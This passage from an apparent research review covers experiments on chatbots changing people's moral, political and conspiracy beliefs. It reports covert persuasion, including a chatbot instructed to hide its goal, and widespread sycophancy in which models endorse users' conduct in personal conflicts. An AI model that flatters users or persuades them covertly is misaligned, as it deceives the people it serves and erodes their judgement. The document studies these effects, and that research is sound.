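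The bridge result still contrasts with Ikeda's experiment, in which advice from GPT-4 had no detectable effect on Japanese participants' judgements about the push. Here, 95 of the 130 participants first opposed the push and 35 approved of it. Forty-eight reversed their judgement, so at least 13 opponents must have switched to approving, even if all 35 who first approved also switched. Ikeda's participants read the advice on their own, whereas these participants had to read a detailed rebuttal aloud, which may be harder to ignore.

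Neither trust in AI nor experience with chatbots predicted who changed sides. Among the students, 84 percent had experience with chatbots, compared with 12 percent of the older adults. People who found the judgement difficult were more likely to reverse it, and on the switch dilemma, people who felt unsure of their first answer were also more likely to do so. Older adults who reversed their judgement on the bridge dilemma had scored lower on nine of the ten parts of an intelligence test than those who kept theirs. This pattern did not appear on the switch dilemma or among the students.

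Tamura and colleagues suggest that some older people relied on the chatbot for part of the thinking to save effort. That would fit the relief explanation of the earlier American results, in which people also accept help with a hard choice. But a person who can't quickly find the flaw in five arguments may also change their answer because they find the arguments good. The researchers did not preregister the study and tested many possible predictors, so the link with intelligence needs to be replicated. They also point out that a reversal isn't necessarily a mistake when a dilemma has no agreed answer.

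### Chatbots with a moral theory

The Cambridge experiments had larger samples and a better comparison than the one in Hong Kong. In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) built two chatbots from OpenAI's GPT-4o and gave each a set of moral principles. One was utilitarian and the other deontological, meaning that it judged acts by moral rules, such as a rule against harming innocent people. Each chatbot argued from its own theory, whatever the participant thought. A separate validation study confirmed that the chatbots' replies matched their principles.

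The researchers measured people's moral leanings with 20 dilemmas about harmful acts. In ten of them, the harm brings a large benefit, so rule-based and outcome-based moral theories disagree about the act. In the other ten, the benefit is too small to justify the harm, so both theories reject it. In an invented example, the act is breaking a man's arm, either to save several lives or to spare several people a long wait.

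The easy cases are there because approval of the hard ones is ambiguous. Someone who would break the arm to save lives may care a great deal about outcomes or may just not mind hurting people. The method separates the two leanings as follows:

- Utilitarian score *U* = share of harms rejected when the benefit is small − share rejected when it is large
- Rule-based score *D* = share of harms rejected when the benefit is large ÷ (1 − *U*)

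A person who rejects nine of the ten harms with small benefits and six of the ten with large ones has a *U* of 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3 and a *D* of 0.6 ÷ 0.7, or about 0.86. Someone who always gives the utilitarian answer has a *U* of 1, so calculating *D* would require dividing by zero. The researchers excluded the few people who answered that way, and this may slightly understate the utilitarian chatbot's effect.

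In the main test of whether the changes lasted, 124 people judged all 20 dilemmas alone. A week later they discussed each dilemma with one of the two chatbots, assigned at random, and judged it again. Two weeks after that, they judged all 20 alone again. The published scores are standardised, so 0 is the average over the whole study and a difference of 1 is about one standard deviation.

| Group and leaning | Before | With the chatbot | Two weeks later |
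|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based chatbot, rule-based score | −0.23 | 0.60 | 0.37 |
| Utilitarian chatbot, utilitarian score | −0.24 | 0.60 | 0.44 |

Each chatbot raised the score for its own theory and left the other score about the same. After two weeks, roughly 70 to 80 percent of the rise remained. The gap between the two groups shrank from d = 0.90 to 0.53 on the rule-based score and from 0.98 to 0.73 on the utilitarian one. These results are easier to trust than the ones from Hong Kong because the groups answered the same questions equally often and differed only in which chatbot they used, so ordinary drift or practice would affect both alike. One weakness is that 34 of the 160 people recruited did not finish all three sessions and were left out of the analysis.

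Lyu and colleagues infer that utilitarian leanings last longer than rule-based ones, because only the rule-based score fell significantly between the last two sessions. But the two scores fell by 0.23 and 0.16, amounts too similar to support much of a difference.

Effects faded more in a study of a related subject with a longer follow-up. In *Deep canvassing using AI*, 1,111 US adults talked with a chatbot about either a neutral topic or immigration, and the immigration conversations were meant to encourage them to see things from an immigrant's perspective. Those conversations slightly reduced prejudice (d = 0.13) and slightly raised support for pro-immigration policies (d = 0.15). Five weeks later, 30 to 40 percent of these effects remained. The comparison is imperfect, because prejudice differs from a verdict on a dilemma and the 2024 election campaign was under way by the time of the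 follow-up. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a change that lasts two weeks will last for months.

### From dilemmas to policies

The Cambridge team ran another experiment to test whether the change extended to political questions. They assigned 274 Americans to the rule-based chatbot, the utilitarian chatbot or no chatbot. After the 20 dilemmas, participants rated 11 proposed laws, which the chatbots had not discussed, on scales from 1 to 7. The proposals included freedom of choice on abortion, compulsory organ donation, a near-total ban on private guns and the use of torture on terrorists.

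Both chatbots again shifted people's moral leanings. Lyu and colleagues then estimated how much this shift changed the policy ratings, which is called an indirect effect. By this estimate, the rule-based chatbot reduced agreement with 10 of the 11 proposals by 0.2 to 0.5 points, and reduced willingness to vote for all of them. The utilitarian chatbot had no significant indirect effect on the ratings of any proposal. The researchers had predicted this because people who care about outcomes can still disagree about what a policy's outcomes will be.

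An indirect effect here is the chatbot's effect on the rule-based score multiplied by the association between that score and agreement with a proposal. The rule-based chatbot raised the score by 0.63 compared with no chatbot. The indirect effect for the abortion proposal was −0.52, which implies that each extra unit of the score went with about 0.8 points less agreement. Because participants were randomly assigned, the 0.63 can be read as the chatbot's effect, but the 0.8 is only a correlation, and people with high rule-based scores may oppose the proposals for other reasons. Several of the estimates also only just exclude zero. Comparing the groups' average policy ratings would have given better evidence than the indirect effects that the chatbot changed political opinions.

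The rule-based chatbot made people less supportive of abortion rights, gun restrictions and torture alike, a combination that matches no recognisable political position. The researchers interpret this as a preference for leaving things as they are, since every proposal was a new law. People may also have got into the habit of saying no. Under a strict rule against harm, the act is wrong in all 20 dilemmas, so this group had probably read 20 arguments for refusing something just before seeing the 11 proposals. The researchers did not ask about the policies again later, when such a habit would have worn off.

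### Hidden intent

In the Hong Kong experiment, the researchers hid the chatbot's purpose from the participants, and they report that nobody noticed it. They measured whether people liked the persuasive chatbot less, or found it less convincing, than the one that chatted about pets, and found no significant difference in either rating. This is weak evidence that participants were unaware of the purpose, because people can recognise a sales pitch and still like the person making it. The researchers did not ask participants whether the chatbot had been trying to change their minds.

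*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) reports two experiments with 2,012 people in which chatbots steered shoppers towards sponsored books. When the researchers asked, only 22 percent of those who had used a covertly persuasive chatbot said they had noticed any bias. Most of the Hong Kong participants may well have missed the attempt to persuade them too, though a chatbot that keeps finding excuses for the culprit in a moral discussion may be easier to see through than one that recommends books.

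Teng and colleagues hid the purpose from everyone, so their results can't show how much the hiding contributed. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, revealed the purpose to only some people, in an experiment on political rather than moral questions. They had 1,500 British adults talk with a chatbot that argued for a policy on behalf of a campaign and was told not to reveal its goal. Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points out of 100 when people saw no notice, and by 13.1 when a label told them they were talking to an AI. It rose by only 6.3 points when the notice also quoted the chatbot's instructions, including the one to conceal its goal.

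Knowing the chatbot's intent mattered much more than knowing it was a machine, which nearly everyone had realised anyway. The notice combined several pieces of information, and learning that the chatbot had orders to hide its goal might have put people off more than the goal itself. Some people may also have reported a smaller change than they felt, to avoid seeming gullible. About half of the effect still remained after full disclosure. If moral conversations work similarly, hiding the intent would explain a good part of the shift in Hong Kong, but not all.

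Secrecy alone doesn't make a chatbot persuasive. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) describes a field experiment in which a chatbot covertly argued against people's views on a universal basic income, a regular payment from the state to everyone. After eight weeks, their attitudes had moved by 0.034 standard deviations. A single open conversation moved attitudes about ten times as much. The open conversation dealt with the policy directly, so the comparison doesn't prove that openness helps. But it suggests that the five minutes of concentrated argument in Hong Kong may have mattered more than the concealment, and that multiplying the effect of such a session by the number of times people use a chatbot isn't a sound way to estimate the total effect.

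### Changed values or changed answers

Both teams that followed up after two weeks conclude that more than ratings changed. Teng and colleagues write of changed moral values, and Lyu and colleagues argue that a change lasting two weeks shows that people had internalised the arguments rather than merely complied. Lasting change is evidence against simple politeness, since participants no longer had a chatbot to agree with. But both teams' later questions were about the same cases that people had discussed, so a participant could have remembered her verdict on the manager, or the argument that had won her over, and repeated it without judging anything else differently.

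The punishment ratings offer a partial test, since someone who comes to think an act less wrong might also want a milder penalty. According to the abstract of the Hong Kong paper, the effects did not extend to punishment, but the detailed results are less clear. Straight after the conversations, punishment ratings had shifted slightly in the chatbot's direction (p = 0.026), but this overall effect was gone two weeks later. In the cases where the chatbot had argued for strictness, however, punishment ratings were significantly higher after two weeks than at the start (4.25 compared with 3.23), though they had not been significantly higher straight after the conversation. With 26 participants, this delayed effect may well be chance. The researchers note that they had instructed the chatbot to change only immorality ratings, and that judgements about punishment also depend on other considerations.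 This is a fair defence, but the results also fit a change limited to the question under discussion.

The way the chatbot argued also suggests a narrow change. The description of the manager is one sentence long and gives no motive or circumstances. A chatbot that asks what pressure he was under, or whether he can still undo the promotion, invites the participant to imagine the missing details. She may then be rating a more forgivable manager by the same standards as before. Her answer could change, perhaps for weeks, without any change in her view of favouritism. Asking her at the follow-up about a case she had never discussed with anyone, such as a headteacher who hires his own nephew, would help to show whether that view had changed too.

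## Chatbots that take the user's side in personal conflicts

In the Hong Kong and Cambridge experiments, researchers instructed the chatbots to argue for a side. An ordinary chatbot has no such instruction when someone describes a quarrel with a partner and asks who was right, but it may still influence the user's judgement through sycophancy, by saying that the user did nothing wrong. Myra Cheng, a computer scientist at Stanford, decided to investigate this after learning that undergraduates were using AI to draft breakup texts, according to Stanford University (2026).

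### How often models endorse what users did

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested 11 LLMs on three collections of text. One held 3,027 requests for personal advice, each with a human reply from Reddit or a professional columnist. GPT-4o labelled every reply according to whether it explicitly endorsed what the user had done or planned to do, explicitly withheld endorsement, or took no clear position. The researchers then calculated:

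- Endorsement rate = explicit endorsements ÷ (explicit endorsements + explicit non-endorsements)

The rate was 39 percent for people's replies and between 77 and 94 percent for the models' replies. The paper describes the models' rate as 48 percent higher on average, but the difference is in percentage points, so the models' average rate was more than twice the human rate.

This measure leaves out replies that took no clear position, which were the majority for both people and models. The first version of the paper (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) gives the full counts. GPT-4o endorsed the user in 577 replies, withheld endorsement in 55 and took no clear position in 2,349. As a share of all replies, GPT-4o endorsed users in 19 percent and people did so in 12 percent, a much smaller gap than the measure shows. They differed more in criticism, with about 19 percent of human replies explicitly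 withholding endorsement, compared with 2 percent of GPT-4o's.

The second collection came from the Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. Cheng and colleagues took 2,000 posts whose top comment had condemned the poster. The models' replies cleared the poster in 51 percent of them. One poster had found no bins in a park and left bags of rubbish hanging on a branch. The top comment said visitors should take their rubbish home, but GPT-4o's reply called the poster's intention to clean up "commendable".

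A model that guessed at random would also clear half of these posters, so the 51 percent could reflect poor judgement as well as sycophancy. A better test is to tell a model about the same conflict from each side. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) calls siding with the user both times "moral sycophancy", which requires inconsistent judgements. The model in *Consistency Is Not Validity* often sided with the user both times.

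The third collection held 6,560 statements about possibly harmful acts, such as copying a supervisor's signature onto documents for a university. On average, the models endorsed the acts 47 percent of the time, with rates ranging from 22 percent for a model from Alibaba's Qwen family to 71 percent for DeepSeek's. This collection had no human comparison, but the wide range suggests that sycophancy depends on how developers train a model. The tests ran from March to August 2025, and newer models may behave differently.

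### Eight rounds with an agreeing chatbot

To find out whether a chatbot's agreement affects people, Cheng and colleagues asked 800 Americans to recall a real conflict similar to one of four examples. In one example, a person had upset their partner by going to an ex's art show without mentioning it. Participants then discussed their own conflict with a version of GPT-4o for eight rounds.

The researchers told one version of the chatbot to view the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and the other to view them as unreasonable, unjustified and unacceptable. Both had to be polite and could suggest an apology or any other action only if the user asked about it. The instructions gave the agreeing chatbot an opinion but did not tell it to change anyone's mind. When the researchers fed the same conversations to GPT-4o and GPT-5 without those instructions, both models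 endorsed users about as often as the agreeing version did.

In two further experiments, 1,605 people imagined themselves in a conflict from Reddit and read a single reply. In one story, a man tells relatives about his wife's pregnancy at his brother's Christmas gathering, three weeks after the brother's wife had a miscarriage. The reply said either that he was in the wrong or that he wasn't. One experiment also varied how warm and human the reply sounded, and the other varied whether participants believed a person or an AI had written it.

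All participants rated how right they thought they were, from 1 to 7. They also rated their willingness to make amends, which combined apologising, doing something to improve the situation and changing something about themselves. The table shows how much higher or lower the average ratings were with an agreeing reply than with a disapproving one.

| Experiment | People | In the right | Willing to make amends |
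|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, tone varied | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined conflict, stated source varied | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Own conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

The effects were unsurprisingly smaller when people discussed their own conflicts, since they already had an opinion and knew things about the quarrel that the chatbot didn't. Even so, a one-point difference on a seven-point scale is large for one conversation.

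After the imagined conflicts, participants wrote a message to the other person. In the disapproving groups, 75 percent apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50 percent in the agreeing groups. Participants had to explain why they were right or wrong, so the messages partly repeat the ratings.

People also preferred the chatbot that agreed with them. In the live experiment, they rated its replies 0.46 points higher in quality and their likelihood of using it again 0.61 points higher. They trusted its competence 0.43 points more and its moral integrity 0.45 points more, on a scale from 0 to 7.

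Neither a warm tone nor the stated source of a reply significantly changed how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends, although people trusted a reply more when they thought a person had written it. As in the trolley experiments, people gave the machine less credit than a human adviser but followed it about as much. A friend who always agrees might do the same harm, but a chatbot is available at any hour and few friends are.

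### How much of the effect comes from disapproval

The live experiment had no rating from before the chat and no neutral chatbot, so the one-point difference could mean that the agreeing chatbot made people feel more right, that the disapproving one made them feel more wrong, or both. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge the lack of a neutral group and explain that people often took "neutral" replies as implicit approval.

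Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, did build a neutral chatbot, by running each reply through the model a second time to remove validating language. In an experiment with 1,099 people, those who talked to the agreeing chatbot blamed the other person no more than those who talked to the neutral one, and were no worse at taking the other person's perspective. Cheng and colleagues asked different questions, so the two sets of results don't contradict each other. But the newer results give some reason to think that disapproval produced a good part of the earlier difference.

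The same team followed 1,364 Americans for three weeks. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations about personal matters, on topics the researchers chose because users had done, or were considering, something that might be unwise. The agreeing chatbot left people no more certain of their views than the neutral one did, but more certain than one that challenged them. It also had no significant effect on intellectual humility.

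People with the agreeing chatbot were nearly as inclined to seek advice from it as from friends and family. They were slightly less satisfied with their real social interactions than people with the neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 out of 7), though they spent no less time with others. Ibrahim and colleagues think that a chatbot's effortless understanding raises the standard by which people judge their friends. The evidence is suggestive, because satisfaction was an exploratory measure and the analysis of what caused the difference relies on correlations.

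### Agreement about politics

*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, by Rathje and colleagues (2025), reports three experiments with 3,285 people on four political topics. After brief conversations with an agreeing chatbot, people held more extreme views and were more certain of them, while a chatbot that disagreed had the opposite effects. The agreeing chatbot also raised people's opinion of themselves, making them more likely to rate themselves above average in qualities such as intelligence and empathy. Ibrahim and colleagues found no such effect after three weeks when they compared their agreeing chatbot with the neutral one (d = 0.06).

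Rathje and colleagues attributed the change in political views to the one-sided facts the chatbot supplied, and people's enjoyment to its validation. If they are right, a chatbot could be pleasant to talk to without making its users more extreme, provided it also gave them facts that challenged their views. Users may not notice when such facts are missing, since participants thought the agreeing chatbot was unbiased and the disagreeing one was highly biased.

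### A conversational style and false health claims

A chatbot's style can also increase trust in a false claim that the user didn't already believe. Liao and Sundar, in *Chat but Verify*, told 477 people that they were testing a new AI health assistant. Each participant chose one question from a list and received an answer containing false information, written in either a more or a less conversational style. Participants found the more conversational version more credible. One of the false claims, according to Liao in McVerry's Penn State news report *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (2026), was that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy in treating cancer.

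Style made no significant difference to moral judgements in the experiment by Cheng and colleagues. This may be because anyone can form an opinion about an ill-timed pregnancy announcement, whereas a reader who knows little about cancer treatment has to decide whether to trust the source.

Liao and Sundar also tested a verification tool that let people check whether evidence supported the answer. Some participants had to click a button to check before continuing, some could click if they wished, some saw only a small warning icon, and some had no tool. Nearly half of those who had the option to check did so. Trust fell only among participants who clicked, not among those who only saw the icon.

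People who choose to check may already be suspicious, so their lower trust doesn't prove that checking caused it. The compulsory button avoids this problem, but it would be tiresome in everyday use. Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) found in *The Decision to Verify* that some users always check a chatbot's answers and others never do, and that a warm style increased agreement with wrong answers. An optional checking tool may therefore give the least help to the people who need it most. There is also no obvious way to build a checking tool for a quarrel between siblings, since nobody has a record of who was right.

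### Why training may reward agreement

Developers often train chatbots by showing people two replies to the same message and asking them to choose the better one. They use many of these choices to train a second model that predicts which reply people will prefer, then adjust the chatbot so that its replies score well on that prediction. If people choose the more flattering reply even slightly more often than it deserves, the adjustment makes flattery more common.

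*ELEPHANT* (2025), an earlier paper on the same kind of sycophancy, examined collections of such choices and found that they implicitly rewarded it. People can reward sycophancy without wanting flattery if they mistake agreement for fairness. In the live experiment by Cheng and colleagues, about as many participants spontaneously described the agreeing chatbot as objective or unbiased (7 percent) as the disapproving one (8 percent). *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) illustrates why the mistake is easy to make. A chatbot is likely to say yes to a user who asks whether films are getting longer, and also to one who asks whether they are getting shorter, but each user sees only one of the answers.

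Ibrahim and colleagues had 500 people try three unlabelled chatbots, one that agreed with them, one that was neutral and one that challenged them. The agreeing chatbot was chosen by 54.6 percent, mostly because they felt it understood them best and was easiest to talk to. They were no more likely than people who chose another chatbot to say that their choice gave the most useful advice. In experiments discussed later, people also rated a chatbot that argued for a conspiracy theory higher than one that argued against it.

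Cheng and colleagues conclude that developers have little commercial reason to reduce sycophancy. That is probably too strong, since OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in 2025 after a public backlash against its flattery. Users can object to obvious flattery, but the agreeing chatbots in these experiments were polite and plausible, which gave them less reason to object.

### When taking the user's side is reasonable

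A chatbot that takes the user's side is sometimes right. For the live experiment, Cheng and colleagues chose kinds of conflict in which either person could reasonably be defended, so some participants who became less willing to apologise may have owed no apology. Neither chatbot judged the cases on their merits. The result shows that a chatbot's opinion affects how people see their own conduct, but it does not show whether agreement made their views less accurate. For the imagined conflicts, the standard was the verdict of a Reddit forum, which has its own norms and can be harsh. However, Cheng and colleagues report similar results on the models' sycophancy when they used other people's judgements instead.

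A chatbot also gets only the user's account, which may leave out what the other person would consider most important. Anyone giving advice faces this difficulty, but it doesn't explain why models side with users more often than people do, because the Reddit commenters read the same one-sided accounts and still condemned the posters. An adviser can ask what the other person would say, but the agreeing chatbot in the live experiment raised the other person's perspective in fewer than 10 percent of its replies.

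Some people who describe a conflict want comfort more than a verdict, and agreement provides it. Participants in another experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues felt more emotional support from the agreeing chatbot than from the neutral one (d = 0.54), and rated the two chatbots' practical advice about equally. Someone who blames themselves for a partner's cruelty may find it both kind and true to hear that they did nothing wrong, but a chatbot that says this to nearly everyone gives them no reason to believe it.

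### Warnings and changes to training

One proposed remedy is to warn users. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, had 2,610 people discuss a real conflict with an agreeing chatbot. A banner saying only that the chatbot was an AI had no detectable effect. A banner saying that it might agree with users even when they were wrong slightly reduced people's trust in the chatbot and their wish to use it again, but did not significantly change how right they felt or their willingness to make amends. The data can't rule out a small benefit, such as a reduction of up to about 0.2 standard deviations in how right people felt.

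In a study of political persuasion, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr found that a notice quoting the chatbot's actual instructions halved the chatbot's effect. A general warning that a chatbot may agree too readily still lets users think it agreed this time because they were right.

In 2026 Anthropic examined a sample of conversations from about 639,000 users of its chatbot Claude and picked out those in which people wanted personal guidance. An automatic classifier checked these for sycophancy, such as giving in when challenged or praising an idea more than it deserved. It found sycophancy in 9 percent of guidance conversations overall, but in 25 percent of those about relationships and 38 percent of those about spirituality (quoted in Willison 2026). Kerns reports in *Selling Sycophancy* that users pushed back against Claude in 21 percent of relationship conversations, compared with 15 percent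 of conversations overall, and that Anthropic considers this pressure one cause of the higher rate of sycophancy in relationship conversations, along with one-sided accounts and strong emotions.

Anthropic then changed the training of its next models. Claude Opus 4.7's sycophancy rate in relationship guidance was half that of its predecessor, Opus 4.6, and the rate also fell in other kinds of guidance. These rates can't be compared with the 51 percent from Reddit, because Cheng and colleagues selected posts whose writers had been judged to be in the wrong, while many of Claude's users were presumably in the right. The classifier also had only the user's side of the story, so it could detect Claude giving in under pressure, but not Claude consistently supporting someone who had treated their partner badly.

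## The 2024 experiment on talking believers out of conspiracy theories

People who talk to a chatbot that agrees with them end up more sure of themselves than people who talk to one that disagrees. Costello and colleagues tested disagreement on beliefs often thought impossible to change. They had GPT-4 Turbo argue with Americans about conspiracy theories they had named and defended in their own words. Rand told Nieman Lab, in *An AI chatbot helped Americans who believe in conspiracy theories* (2024), that no human expert could realistically debunk the wide variety of theories participants believed, which is one reason for using an LLM.

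The paper appeared in *Science* in September 2024 and became the best-known study in this field. In June 2026 the journal warned readers about errors in the data. The researchers have since corrected them and say the conclusions stand.

### From a participant's theory to a second rating

The researchers ran Study 1 in January 2024 with members of a paid online panel, recruited to match the US census on age, gender, race and ethnicity. To take part, people had to write a few coherent sentences, because the experiment depended on their willingness to write. They first rated 15 well-known conspiracy theories, such as the claim that NASA staged the moon landings, along with three true ones. After an unrelated task, the researchers asked them to describe a significant conspiracy theory that they found credible, and then the evidence or events that had first led them to believe it.

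GPT-4 Turbo condensed each answer into one sentence. The researchers told it to write a plain assertion that the participant would accept as accurate, without calling it a conspiracy theory or a belief. Participants then rated their belief in this sentence from 0 to 100. This gave everyone the same kind of question, although hardly any two participants had described their theory in the same way. The researchers call the theory in the sentence the focal conspiracy. According to the paper, they excluded from the analysis anyone who had not named a conspiracy theory, who rated it below 50 or who thought the summary was wrong.

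A computer then randomly assigned 60 percent of participants to a debunking dialogue, a conversation in which the chatbot had instructions to argue against the focal conspiracy. The chatbot opened by answering the reasons the participant had written down, and the two then exchanged messages for three rounds, which took 8.4 minutes on average. The chatbot often wrote hundreds of words per message, and it couldn't search the internet.

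The other 40 percent talked to the same model about the American medical system, their experiences with firefighters, or whether cats are better than dogs. The model had instructions to debate the people who discussed pets, so that group also spent several minutes arguing with a chatbot. Afterwards everyone rated the sentence again. The three control groups did not differ significantly, which suggests that contradiction alone doesn't lower belief in a conspiracy theory, though each group had only about a hundred people in Study 1.

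Study 2 followed in February and March, with a few changes. The researchers dropped the opening list of 15 theories because reading it might have given participants ideas. They also made their question more neutral by asking about theories of secret plans that "some people" call conspiracy theories. They disabled pasting so that participants couldn't easily have another chatbot write their answers.

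### Aliens at a Miami mall

One participant, whose conversation Nieman Lab printed, believed that aliens had recently been at a shopping mall in Miami. The media had reported a fight among juveniles, but the participant had seen a video of what looked like an alien and wondered why every police officer in the city would turn up for an unarmed fight. GPT-4 Turbo summarised this in a sentence saying that aliens had recently been present and the media had misconstrued it, which the participant rated 78.

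The chatbot began by agreeing that the police response was puzzling. It then suggested that police often arrive in force at crowded places in case things get worse, and that the video might show a costume, a prank or a shadow. It added that a real alien visit would probably have drawn attention from scientists around the world.

The participant was not convinced. They asked why nobody had been arrested if a photo showed police around a figure, and why the place was so lit up. The chatbot replied that police use bright lights to see what they are doing, and that they may have briefly detained someone and let them go. It added that a misreported scuffle was a much simpler explanation than a secret alien visit. The participant said, "I think you are right", and accepted that the incident had perhaps been an overblown altercation. After a last round of mostly friendly remarks, the participant's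 rating was 12.

The conversation shows what the researchers meant by tailoring, since a standard rebuttal about aliens would not explain the lighting at this particular mall. It is a weaker example of persuasion by facts, because the incident was recent and the model, which had no internet access, probably had no information about it. Nearly everything the model offered was a possible explanation. It also cited the lack of official acknowledgement as evidence against aliens, which a more determined believer could have taken as evidence of a cover-up.

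The chatbot had more information to draw on when discussing older theories. The Los Angeles Times' *Why AI is better than humans at talking people out of their...* (2024) gives examples. One participant argued that jet fuel doesn't burn hot enough to melt steel, so planes couldn't have brought down the twin towers. The chatbot replied that the fuel can reach 1,832 degrees Fahrenheit, which weakens steel enough for a building to collapse even if the steel doesn't melt. Another participant believed the royal family had killed Princess Diana so that Charles could remarry, and the chatbot pointed out that he waited eight years to do so.

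### How far belief fell

The table gives the results as *Science* published them in 2024. The ranges in brackets are 95 percent confidence intervals.

| Result | Study 1 | Study 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in belief beyond the control group's, in points | 16.8 (13.8 to 19.7) | 12.3 (10.1 to 14.7) |
| Fall after a debunking dialogue, in percent | 21.4 | 19.4 |
| Fall after a neutral chat, in percent | 1.0 | 2.9 |
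| Effect size *d* | 1.15 | 0.79 |

These effects are far larger than the average of 0.16 that Stasielowicz found for earlier interventions, but part of the difference arises because the analysis included only believers. Nobody in it started below 50, so the standard deviation of the first ratings in Study 1 was only about 15 (16.8 ÷ 1.15). In a group with twice the spread, the same fall would give a *d* of just under 0.6, still more than three times the earlier average.

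Few participants left during the conversations (1.8 percent in Study 1 and 3.7 percent in Study 2), and about as many left the control chats as the debunking dialogues. The results are therefore unlikely to be due to stubborn believers dropping out.

Writing out their reasons could have distorted people's first rating, for instance by making them feel more committed than usual. The researchers could check this for 303 people in Study 1 whose theory closely matched one of the 15 on the opening list, which they had rated before writing anything. Their belief in the list's version fell 12.0 points more after a debunking dialogue than after a neutral chat, which is less than 16.8 points but still a large effect.

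### What a 20 percent reduction means

Newspapers mostly reported the result as a 20 percent reduction in belief, which is the fall in the average rating as a share of its starting value. In Study 1 the average fell 18 points, from about 84 to about 66. The 20 percent figure includes any fall that would have happened without any argument, which was very little in Study 1. In Study 2, subtracting the control group's fall leaves 16 or 17 percent.

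The average rating after the conversation was still well above 50, so the typical participant had become less sure of the theory but still thought it more likely true than false. The one-fifth drop in average belief is therefore not the share of believers who gave up the theory, although that share was of a similar size. In Study 1, 27.4 percent of people fell below the midpoint after a debunking dialogue, compared with 2.4 percent after a neutral chat.

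The researchers describe these people as having become uncertain, although a rating below 50 leans towards "false". Crossing the midpoint is also a crude measure, since a drop from 52 to 48 counts but a drop from 100 to 55 does not. According to the magazine Nautilus, about another quarter of participants became less certain without reaching the midpoint. If so, roughly half of the participants hardly changed their minds.

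Robbie Sutton, a social psychologist at the University of Kent who studies conspiracy beliefs, told the Los Angeles Times that he saw "more resistance than there is open-mindedness", because most participants kept their belief after a competent and respectful chatbot had rebutted it. But one in four changed sides in under ten minutes, which is hard to reconcile with the view the researchers set out to test, that psychological needs make believers nearly impossible to reach with facts. Costello told Axios, in *Chatbots can chip away at belief in conspiracy theories* (2024), that the conversations were not "a miracle cure".

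### Ten days and two months later

The researchers asked participants in Study 1 to repeat their ratings after ten days and after two months. Average belief in the focal conspiracy had not changed significantly since the end of the conversation at either point. At two months the estimated change was 0.03 points, with a confidence interval from about −2.2 to 2.3, so the data rule out more than a small amount of fading. In the Cambridge experiments, a fifth or more of the shift in moral judgements had faded within two weeks.

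About 16 percent of participants did not return after ten days, and about 32 percent after two months. Those who dropped out after a debunking dialogue had started with beliefs similar to those of the people who stayed. As a stricter test, the researchers assumed that everyone missing had gone back to their original belief, and still found an effect of 12.7 points. They put the missing share at 14 percent, which suggests that this test covers only the first follow-up. If everyone missing at two months had gone back to their original belief, the effect would be roughly 11 points by my calculation.

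The follow-ups make a pure demand effect less likely, since anyone who lowered their rating just to please the researchers would have had to keep up the pretence for two months.

### People with more at stake

The conversations' effect varied with how strongly people believed the theory at the start, and it was clearly smaller when the theory mattered more to them. In Study 2, participants had rated how important the theory was to their understanding of the world on a scale from 0 to 8. Among those who gave the highest rating, belief fell 5.8 points more than in the control group, about half the overall effect. The confidence interval runs from 0.3 to 11.4, so the true effect on these people could be close to zero or about as large as the average. The paper's results are more mixed than Walsh reported in *MIT study*, an article from the university where Rand worked. Walsh wrote that the conversations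 worked equally well on strong and weak beliefs.

By chance, people in the debunking group of Study 2 also cared slightly less about their theories than people in the control group (3.4 against 3.8 on the importance scale). That difference is too small to explain the overall result, but it may have contributed a little.

The chatbot reduced belief more in people who believed nearly everything on the opening list of conspiracy theories than in people with one all-important theory. Among the tenth of participants with the highest scores on the list, the effect was about 9 points. The effect was also larger in people who trusted AI or institutions, which makes sense because the chatbot's evidence often came from official sources.

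The researchers sorted the theories into 12 common types and found a significant effect in all but one, with no significant difference between types overall. Theories about the assassination of President Kennedy were among the most common. Belief that the 2020 US presidential election was stolen fell by 10.6 points more than in the control group, and belief in Covid-19 theories fell by 11.8 points more.

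The results don't show how the chatbot would do with the most committed believers. Participants were people who take surveys for money, and the researchers acknowledge that they did not test people active in conspiracy groups.

### Other theories and plans to act

The debunking dialogues also lowered belief in theories they had not covered. In Study 1, participants rated the list of 15 again at the end, and the researchers excluded any item that matched the theory the person had discussed. Average belief in the rest fell by 3.1 points after a debunking dialogue and rose by 1.6 after a neutral chat. For theories that the person had believed at the start, it fell by 9.4 points after a debunking dialogue and by 3.3 after a neutral chat. Two months later, the groups still differed by 5.3 points on these theories.

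Rand told the Los Angeles Times that the conversations made people "less generally conspiratorial". That would be more welcome if people had learned to tell true theories from false ones than if they had simply come to doubt anything that sounds like a conspiracy theory. The three true items on the list are a way to test which happened. They concerned the tobacco industry, the CIA's MK-Ultra experiments with drugs and mind control, and Operation Northwoods, a US military proposal to stage attacks and blame them on Cuba.

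The researchers subtracted each person's belief in the false theories from their belief in the true ones. This gap widened by 1.5 points more after a debunking dialogue than after a neutral chat, which was not quite significant (p = 0.056). Belief in the false theories had fallen by nearly 5 points relative to the control group, so the smaller change in the gap implies that belief in the true ones fell too, by perhaps 3 points. The researchers suggest that people answered the true items carelessly because most of the items listed were false. Even so, the spillover looks more like general scepticism than a better ability to tell true theories from false ones.

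In Study 2, the researchers asked participants what they intended to do. After a debunking dialogue, participants were more willing to ignore or unfollow social media accounts that promoted their theory, and to ignore or argue with people who believed it. These shifts were moderate, about 0.4 standard deviations. Willingness to join a protest in support of the theory fell slightly but not significantly, and few people had wanted to join one to begin with.

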